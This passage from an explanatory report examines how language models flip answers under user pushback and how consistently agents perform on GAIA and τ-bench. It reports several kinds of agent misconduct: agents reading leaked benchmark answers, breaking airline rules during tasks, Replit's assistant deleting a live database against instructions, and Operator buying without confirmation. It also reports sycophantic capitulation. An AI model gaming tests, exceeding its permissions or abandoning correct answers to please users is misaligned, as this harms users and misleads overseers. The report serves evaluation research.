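Huang and Zhang (2026) added that control in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. In the control, the user asked for the answer again without expressing doubt. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in about 760,000 short conversations. They measured the effect of a challenge as the share of answers that changed after it, minus the share that changed in the control.

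The main test used 240 short moral stories, in which the model had to say whether the narrator had done something wrong. The rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer rose by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, a model's rank under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank under the other (the average correlation was −0.01). A buyer who tests only with "Are you sure?" could therefore choose an assistant that often changes its answer when a user suggests a different one.

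Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, confirmed that a suggested answer matters. The three small, openly available models they tested followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the user named an answer. They also warn against recording only a model's most likely reply, because a model that gives way in 20% of runs would then appear never to give way.

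Models switched to the user's opinion most easily on stories that they judged differently from run to run. But Claude Sonnet 5 also switched on some stories that it had always judged the same way. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. The model had called this acceptable in all 21 earlier runs, then called it wrong after the user said it was wrong.

Claude Opus 5, by contrast, showed no such weakness even on the stories it was least sure about. That is reassuring if its first judgements were sound. But Huang and Zhang measured only whether verdicts changed and did not treat the stories' consensus labels as the truth, so the result doesn't show whether the model was right to keep its verdicts.

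### Why never changing is a bad target

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect result in the FlipFlop experiment, as Laban and colleagues point out. It would also repeat every mistake. Suppose that three assistants each answer 100 questions and the user challenges every answer (the figures are invented):

| Assistant | Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after the challenge |
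|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Yielding | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Selective | 80 | 2 | 10 | 88 |

The stubborn and yielding assistants end with the same accuracy, but the yielding one changed ten users' right answers to wrong ones and ten other users' wrong answers to right ones. Counting changed answers would rank the yielding assistant worst, with 20 changes, and would penalize the selective one for its ten corrections.

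An attentive user can learn something from whether the yielding assistant keeps its answer. Of the 80 answers it keeps, 70 (87.5%) are right. When it changes an answer, the old and new answers are equally likely to be right, so the user needs to check elsewhere to find out which is right. The stubborn assistant insists on every answer, so the user learns nothing from its insistence.

Even a score designed to reward both firmness and correction can fail to distinguish correcting a wrong answer from abandoning a right one. Saadat and Nemzer give a model two points for a question it answers correctly both before and after being challenged, and one point if it is right only once, whichever time that is. Adding up the points gives the same result as averaging the model's accuracy at the two stages.

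Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, keeps the two apart. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore raises accuracy when the initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). The yielding assistant abandons 12.5% of its right answers (k) and corrects 50% of its wrong ones (c), so its break-even point is 0.5/0.625, or 80%. Its initial accuracy was also 80%, so challenges leave its overall accuracy unchanged. Yielding at the same rates does more harm when the first answers are more accurate. On easier questions, where the assistant was right 95% of the time, it would abandon about 12 right answers for every 100 questions and correct only two or three wrong ones.

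Based on Saadat and Nemzer's counts, Gemini 3 Pro's break-even point for "Are you sure?" was about 95%, above its starting accuracy of 84.5%. GPT-5.2's break-even point was about 14%, far below its starting accuracy of 66.5%.

### When does a second look help?

Lee's experiments with four small models suggest that challenging a model's answer is more likely to improve accuracy if the model can write a longer reply. With at most 96 tokens per reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on a multiple-choice test, and accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2%. It also abandoned more of its right answers (13.6% instead of 8.4%), but accuracy still rose by 5.7 points. Tests that cut replies short can therefore make a challenge look more harmful than it is.

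Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both changed many answers when challenged, but only Sonnet's changes tended to help. Sonnet often rethought the problem. On arithmetic problems about counters that change over many rounds, it showed its working in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite challenges, and those replies usually ended with the right answer. Haiku tended to give way instead. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it mostly switched without any visible calculation, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

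A second look doesn't always help, though. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, with short factual answers, challenges that gave no reason led the model to abandon right answers, but neither challenging it nor asking again corrected wrong ones. This fits the results for paraphrases, where reasoning helped with mathematics but not with obscure facts. Very small models may gain little from a second look. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected at most 14% of their wrong ones.

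Too little reasoning can also make a model stubborn. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) scores yielding and stubbornness separately. GPT-5 scored 0.1 or less on both in most settings, but in one scenario, at the lowest reasoning setting, it scored 0.76 for stubbornness and zero for yielding.

Simulated users usually challenge right and wrong answers alike, while real users probably challenge wrong ones more often, because they know something about their own affairs. Suppose that people challenge 12 of the yielding assistant's 20 wrong answers but only 8 of its 80 right ones. It would correct six wrong answers and abandon one right one, finishing with 85 right answers instead of 80. The stubborn assistant would still have 80. An assistant that rechecks its answer when a user doubts it is therefore more useful in practice than these tests suggest. GPT-5.2's break-even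 point was 14%, so "Are you sure?" would have improved its accuracy only if fewer than about one in seven of the challenged answers had been right.

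## Are agents reliable when requests are reworded or repeated?

An unreliable agent can do more harm than an unreliable chatbot because it also changes bookings and spends money. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newer agents completed far more tasks but were only slightly more likely to get the same result twice. Rewording the requests reduced the agents' accuracy by 4% to 24%.

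### What the agents had to do

The study used two public tests. GAIA, short for General AI Assistants, consists of questions that are simple for people but require an agent to search the web, read files or run code. People usually get more than 90% of them right. The study used 165 questions. An answer counted only if it matched the reference answer, apart from small differences in formatting.

The other test was the airline part of τ-bench. In each task, a simulated customer has an identity and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent has a database and the airline's rules. Software then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

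They planned to run each task five times in its original wording. GPT-4o also wrote five paraphrases of each task, imitating hurried users who abbreviate, mistype and leave out words. For example, one GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase of it reads "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

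In two further tests, the researchers made some of the agent's tools fail and changed the format of its data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

The repeated runs were not identical. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults, which could make them look less consistent. The simulated customer is also a language model, so its wording may vary from run to run.

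### How the scores work

Outcome consistency takes the score for a single task, (2p − 1)², and averages it over all T tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. Prompt robustness compares two average success rates:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on paraphrases / accuracy on original wording, 1)

Because of the cap at 1, an agent gets no extra credit for doing better on the paraphrases.

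Suppose two agents attempt four tasks, with five runs in the original wording and one run for each of five paraphrases. They do equally well on the original wording but differ on the paraphrases (all the figures are invented):

| Task | Successes with original wording, both agents | Consistency score | Successes on paraphrases, agent A | Successes on paraphrases, agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a flight | 5 | 1.00 | 4 | 3 |
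| Cancel a booking | 4 | 0.36 | 2 | 3 |
| Refund a ticket | 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 4 |
| Add a bag | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| All tasks | 12 of 20 | 0.60 on average | 9 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Both agents have an outcome consistency of 0.60. Agent A's accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, so its prompt robustness is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Agent B's accuracy stays at 60%, so its prompt robustness is a perfect 1.

Outcome consistency is easier to understand as the chance that two different runs of the same task disagree. If C is the outcome consistency and K is the number of runs per task, that chance is (1 − C)/2 × K/(K − 1). For these agents, C is 0.6 and K is 5, so the chance is 25%.

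### More accurate, but not much more consistent

The team publishes its results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages scores from the two tests. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 0.96, probably for GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 scores 0.95.

Princeton University's *Provider* and Princeton University's *Benchmark* break the scores down further. The table shows six of the agents, with GPT-5.2 at its setting without extra reasoning:

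| Model | GAIA: accuracy | GAIA: outcome consistency | GAIA: prompt robustness | τ-bench: accuracy | τ-bench: outcome consistency | τ-bench: prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
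| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5 got almost twice as many GAIA questions right as GPT-5.2, and rewording hurt it much less, but its outcome consistency barely changed. With five runs per question, its score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same question had different outcomes about a quarter of the time. Google's newer models improved on both robustness to rewording and outcome consistency.

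An agent can improve without its consistency score changing, though, because constant failure counts as consistent. A task that goes from never working to always working leaves the score where it was. On GAIA, the weakest of the 15 agents got only 12.9% of the questions right, yet its outcome consistency was 0.84, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. Smaller models probably also score well partly because they fail the same tasks every time.

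The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the cost of a task could change a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

The study's main claim is that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. From the lowest-ranked agent on the tracker to the highest, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rises only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the two scales aren't really comparable. With five runs per task, even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 for outcome consistency, and a weak agent can easily score 0.9 for robustness because it has little accuracy to lose. If improvement is measured by how much the distance from a perfect score shrinks, it is 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, a much smaller difference.

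The score's separate parts support the claim better. Between the same two agents, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82, robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the gain. It is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported a confidence of 1 would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so part of what the study counts as better reliability may just be better accuracy.

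The newest model on the tracker is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so these results don't cover the leading models of December 2026. Another model from 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash, was also inconsistent across repeated runs in DMAIC-Bench.

### Are tool failures really easier to handle than rewording?

On the tracker, all 15 agents kept more of their accuracy when tools failed than when requests were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool sounds like a bigger problem than a casually worded request.

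The two tests weren't equally severe, however. The software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls but then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. According to the published pseudocode, the agent therefore saw an error in only 2.1% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that made ten calls would see at least one error in about 19% of its tasks, and it could try the tool again. The paraphrases, by contrast, changed the request in every run. The results are good evidence that agents can cope with occasional tool errors, but they don't show that tool failures are generally easier to handle than rewording. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 even kept less of its accuracy with faults (62%) than with paraphrases (73%).

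Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question asks directly for the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps. It also asks for "recent" census data instead of the most recent. The paper describes a filter for stray formatting and very short texts, but no check that the paraphrases were equivalent. Faulty paraphrases inflated some of Faghih and colleagues' results. The agents could be less sensitive to wording than these scores suggest, or more sensitive if many of the paraphrases made tasks easier.

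Rewording tended to hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench, though it hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro about equally on both. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same booking. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the results.

### What the rewording score leaves out

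Prompt robustness compares averages, so opposite changes on individual tasks can cancel out, as they can with paraphrased questions. Agent B in the example scored a perfect 1 only because it gained two successes at adding a bag and lost two at moving a flight.

Comparing individual runs would show that agent B's results are more sensitive to wording than agent A's, even though B's prompt robustness is higher. For both agents, two runs with the original wording disagree 25% of the time. When one of the two runs uses a paraphrase of the same task, they disagree 31% of the time for agent A and 42% for agent B. Rewording therefore adds 6 percentage points of disagreement for A and 17 for B.

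The ratio also depends on an agent's original accuracy. On GAIA, rewording lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by about 9 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by about 11. Gemini still has the better ratio, 0.86 against 0.73, because its original accuracy was higher. An airline estimating how many more customers would have trouble would need the loss in percentage points.

The τ-bench scores rest on few runs. The paper describes five runs per task, or 130 in all, but the tracker's figures fit only three per task, or 78 in all. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%, which matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. The 60.3% in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* matches 47 successes in 78 runs.

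GPT-5.5 attempted each of the 26 tasks three times. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 means that all three runs had the same outcome on 21 tasks and mixed outcomes on the other five. It must have succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, and at least once on 23 or 24. By a rough calculation, chance alone could change its prompt robustness score by about 0.1, so its perfect score is weak evidence that rewording doesn't affect its performance.

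### Corrections, leaks and the choice of software

The researchers corrected their consistency formula after several readers noticed a mistake. Princeton University's *Methodology* gives the original:

1 − s² / (p(1 − p) + ε)

Here s² is the sample variance of the runs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With five runs, s² is 5/4 of p(1 − p), so any task with mixed results scored about −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which every run agreed. In the example, it would have been 0.5 instead of 0.6. This score is easy to understand, but it treats one failure in five runs the same as a nearly even split. Scores from before the correction, such as the range of 30% to 75% in Rabanser and colleagues' companion article, can't be compared with the current ones.

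The team also found three ways agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file the agent could open, some folder names revealed which test it was taking, and copies of the answers were available online, where the agent often went straight to them. The final results come from a version without these leaks. The researchers also added a missing software component. Without it, the agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, and those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent.

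τ-bench has had problems of its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original 50 airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 checked ones, so faulty tasks can make an agent look much worse than it is. And according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, the group had to withdraw some earlier results because one of its agent programs contained examples from the test.

Each test in the reliability study used a single harness (the software around the model). For GAIA, this was the group's own HAL Generalist Agent. The choice of harness can greatly affect scores. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% on it with the HAL Generalist Agent and 42.2% with another harness, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists a score of 77.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own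 coding agent. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that correcting a few grading errors by hand widened the gap.

CORE-Bench measured accuracy rather than consistency, but software that more than doubles a model's success rate could well change how much its results vary. A company building an agent on one of these models should therefore repeat the measurements with its own software.

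### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so developers could argue that they only need to raise accuracy. The consistency formula partly supports this argument. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

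Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can still range from 0.36 to 1, and an airline can route difficult bookings to its staff only if the agent fails on the same kinds of booking each time. The reply is convincing for agents like those in the study, the best of which averaged about 80% accuracy.

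They think even 99% accuracy would be too low for high-stakes work without supervision, and they would want between 99.9% and 99.999% before they stopped worrying about reliability. An airline with 10,000 requests a day would have about 100 failures a day at 99%, ten at 99.9%, and one every ten days at 99.999%.

Their prediction that language-model agents are not on track to reach such levels is more speculative. They acknowledge that their own trend, extended in a straight line, would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years, but they reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. They may be right, but with only 26 and 165 tasks, their tests could hardly distinguish 99.9% reliability from 99.999%.

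### Assisting a person or acting alone

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether somebody checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant with little lost time, but if a customer-service agent refunds the wrong amount, the money is already gone. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable as a customer-service agent.

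A company might save time by letting an agent act alone when it is confident and having staff review the rest. This works only if the agent is usually more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 gave a randomly chosen success a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure about 72% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash the figure was 52%, and guessing would give 50%. Gemini was slightly more accurate on these tasks, but its ratings would have been almost useless for deciding which tasks to check.

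An agent can also complete a task while breaking a rule, for example by changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged at least one broken rule in about 6% of GPT-5.5's τ-bench runs. Across all the models, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Similar failures have happened outside tests. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their tests could have revealed both weaknesses beforehand, though this is easier to claim in hindsight. The Operator case shows the risk of relying on the agent to ask permission. A payment system that refuses any purchase the user hasn't approved would block it even if the agent doesn't ask.

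## Why does wording matter to a language model, and what reduces the effect?

Researchers have proposed three main causes of brittleness. A model may store a fact but retrieve it only when the question is phrased in a familiar way. Its training may have prepared it mainly for complete requests in a single message. And the servers that run it can introduce tiny rounding differences that occasionally change a word in its answer. The evidence is strongest for the retrieval problem, at least in small models, and weakest for the effect of single-message training.

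### Knowing a fact but missing it

Two wordings of a question give a model two different starting points. Suppose an architect called Berg designed a town's library, and another called Lund designed its school. Two people ask about the library, and the model gives the next word these probabilities (the figures are invented):

| Prompt | "Berg" (right) | "Lund" (wrong) | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
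| "Who designed the library?" | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| "The library was whose work?" | 30% | 45% | 25% |

If the software always picks the most likely word, the common wording always gets the right answer and the rare wording never does. With random sampling, the common wording gets it 60% of the time and the rare wording 30%. The model has learned something about Berg, but the rare wording doesn't make his name the most likely word.

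In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) produced this effect deliberately by teaching small models the capitals of invented countries. They trained one copy of Pythia-410M on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and another copy on the same facts written in five forms, including a question and an instruction. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements, so any difference in how they retrieved the new facts had to come from the earlier stage.

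Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got none right, while the copy that had earlier practised other forms got 97.7% right. Neither had seen a list entry in training. Quadrupling the training on the new facts didn't help the first copy. Earlier practice in other forms helped even when the practised facts were wrong, because the model carried over a way of responding to a kind of prompt. After practising with incorrect capitals, a model still got 63.9% of the list entries right.

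Jang and colleagues also changed the model's internal state, the numbers it has computed from the prompt just before it answers. Copying the state from the statement prompt into the list prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and copying in the other direction cut accuracy on statements from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, so the swap wasn't simply supplying the answer.

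This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters and from facts stated in rigid sentences. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 60.3% of the list entries right without help. Large assistants were trained on facts and questions in far more forms, so they probably rarely fail completely, as Pythia did.

The best evidence for large models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. It counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them reversed (for example, asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts,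 but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model passed all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%.

Calderon and colleagues also found no significant overall difference between questions that followed Wikipedia's wording closely and more natural rephrasings. This counts against the idea that one style of phrasing is generally better, but rephrasing could still help with some facts and hurt with others, because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall results. The direction of the question mattered more, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

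Rewording a prompt often changes the results of smaller models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the combination of wording and example. A wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so users can't solve the problem by finding a single best template.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering*, an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants by Xie, Liang and colleagues, links specialist terms and explicit instructions to more stable results. This fits the case of Maslow's "hierarchy of needs", where a synonym replaced the term that identified the theory. The paper also reports that scores vary less for prompts with higher averages, partly because scores near 100% have little room to vary.

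Rewording a question can reverse a model's answer. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that can read images, two questions about the same chest X-ray. The probability of "yes" as opposed to "no", converted from the reported log-odds, was 99.98% for "Is there pleural effusion?" and 35% for "Is pleural fluid present?" One internal feature was active only for the second question, and undoing the change in that feature raised the probability of "yes" for that question to 88%.

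The feature therefore helped cause this flip, though it accounted for only 28% of the shift in log-odds. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. But both questions in their example ask whether fluid is present, so this explanation doesn't fit.

### Has training favoured complete requests?

Sadrieh describes standard instruction training as pairing each instruction with one expected response and making that response more likely. If most of the instructions are complete, few examples train the model to wait for a missing detail or abandon an early guess.

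Tests can add to the problem by rewarding guesses over clarifying questions. If a test grades only the first reply, a clarifying question scores zero, while a guess with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average. A developer who uses such scores to choose between training methods will tend to choose the one that produces a model that guesses.

This would explain why assistants often answer before they have all the details, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The best of it is the finding in *Found in Conversation* that training closed most of the performance gap between conversations and single messages on maths problems. This shows that training can change the behaviour, but not that a lack of such training caused it. A better test, following the design of Jang and colleagues, would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with complete requests and the other with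 the details spread over several messages, and then compare them on new tasks.

### How other people's requests can change a reply

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240.

A shared server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the software groups the numbers it adds. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is busy than when it is quiet. This usually makes no difference, but if the two most likely words have scores of 8.000 and 7.999, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, and all the text after that word can then change too.

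Thinking Machines demonstrated this by giving a large Qwen 3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

Small numerical differences can change a model's text without making it worse, but long calculations are more vulnerable to them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across these combinations, even though the software always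 picked the most likely token. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. In reasoning models, the two most likely tokens often had nearly equal probabilities, which makes it more likely that a small numerical difference will reverse their order.

The number format a model computes in can change its replies, even on a single machine. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the small model TinyLlama gave identical replies whenever the researchers reran it in one 16-bit format, but many replies changed when they switched to another.

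Thinking Machines removed the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order however busy the server was. All 1,000 replies about Feynman then matched, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. With this change, rerunning a prompt gives the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong, but rephrasing the prompt can still change it. Rounding differences are also tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally likely, and they are unlikely to explain a shift as large as MedGemma's.

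### Voting over several wordings

One way to reduce the effect of wording is to run several wordings of a question separately and take the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 70% of wordings. A majority vote over five independent wordings would be right 84% of the time. On a harder question, where the model is right in only 30% of wordings, the vote would be right 16% of the time.

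Across these two questions, voting leaves average accuracy at 50% but makes the answers more consistent. Two single answers to the same question would disagree 42% of the time, while two separate votes would disagree 27% of the time.

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on prompts that varied in layout but not in wording. Over ten tasks, voting across layouts cut the average gap between the best and worst layouts from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model, and every extra layout in the vote required another run.

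Voting can improve accuracy more when a question has many possible answers and the errors are scattered among them. If 40% of wordings lead to the right answer and each of six wrong answers gets 10%, the right one will usually win. It will usually lose if most wordings lead to the same popular misconception. Voting is also hard to apply to open-ended writing, where no two replies match. An agent has to hold the vote before it acts, so that it books only one flight, for example.

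Seleznyov and colleagues also tested other remedies on 52 tasks with eight openly available models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples, three of them did as follows:

| Remedy | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for answers the model gives too often (batch calibration) | Higher for all eight models | Smaller for six |
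| Averaging the model's probabilities over several layouts | Lower | Smaller for four |
| Extra training on varied layouts | Much higher | Smaller for one, larger for one, no clear change for six |

Batch calibration looks like the best of these, since it improved both measures with almost no extra computation. However, it assumes that the possible answers are about equally common. In a test where one answer was correct 90% of the time, its performance fell more than any other method's. In a mailbox where nine messages in ten are harmless, it could push a model towards labelling too many harmless messages as fraud. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

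When probabilities were averaged across layouts, one bad layout could lower the average. A majority vote limits this effect because each layout gets only one vote.

Extra training produced the opposite pattern from voting, in that the trained models got many more answers right but remained about as sensitive to layout as before. The gain also depended on suitable examples. When the training examples came from a different dataset, accuracy fell below that of the untrained models.

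### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can also penalize a model during training for treating two wordings differently. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried this with MedGemma, and the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question. It was then almost perfectly consistent, but its accuracy fell to the level of chance. They solved this by minimizing two penalties together:

L = L_consistency + λ × L_accuracy

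L_consistency grows as the probabilities for the two wordings move apart, and L_accuracy grows as the probability of the right answer falls. λ sets the weight of L_accuracy. A model that always answers "Yes" still has no consistency penalty, but it now has a large accuracy penalty.

With both penalties, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions about chest X-rays, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On a second set of X-rays, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The penalties therefore mainly made the answers more consistent. The starting rate also overstates how often MedGemma flips in general, because the researchers picked test pairs on which it was close to undecided. In the wider collection, only 0.16% of pairs flipped.

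Developers can also train a model to be consistent without knowing the right answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 4 to 15 versions of each prompt and trained it towards its own majority answer, skipping any question without a clear majority. Across 11 datasets, agreement between answers to different versions rose by 11.6% on average. F1, a measure of how well the model classifies, rose by 8.9% on average and improved on nine of the datasets.

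Training a model to copy its own most common answer can make it more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) plausibly explains that correct answers are more likely than invented ones to recur when a question is reworded. But if the most common answer is a myth, this training will teach the model to repeat it however the question is worded.

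Simpler training may work just as well as special consistency methods. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 that involved other kinds of task. The consistency methods rarely beat ordinary training on varied prompts, in which each batch of examples used a single template. For Llama 3.2 1B, this simple method raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the expected text. The consistency methods worked as designed on the training tasks, but the effect mostly didn't carry over to new ones.

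Even after the best training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40–57% of performance. This measure is harsh because it compares extremes and some templates differed in structure as well as wording. But the remaining gap shows that training on varied prompts only partly solves the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, several of the methods lowered the score on the worst template.

One obstacle is that training on different wordings of the same example can adjust a model's parameters in opposite directions. Sadrieh found that this happened with at least two wordings for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the adjustments cancels some of them out, so he kept only those that agreed with the majority direction. This nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, but only when training could adjust all of the model's parameters.

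### Letting the model reason first

Reasoning before answering can improve accuracy as well as consistency. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning let models built for it recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. It also narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from about 9 points to 2. These were simple facts that needed no calculation, so the reasoning text probably helped the models find what they had stored.

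Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the models hadn't stored. This may explain why reasoning made the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 less stable on obscure questions, since small models store fewer facts. For example, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had not stored 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Reasoning also takes more computing for each answer, including the many that the model would have got right anyway.

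### Condensing the conversation

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shortens the conversation history to deal with details that arrive in separate messages, which none of the methods above does. After every four exchanges, a second model works in the background to condense them into one short exchange that keeps the important details. The assistant uses the short version from the sixth message on. A simple rule skips this step if it seems likely to lose information.

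These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on the tasks with right or wrong answers:

| Task | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, condensed | Tokens of history, full | Tokens of history, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
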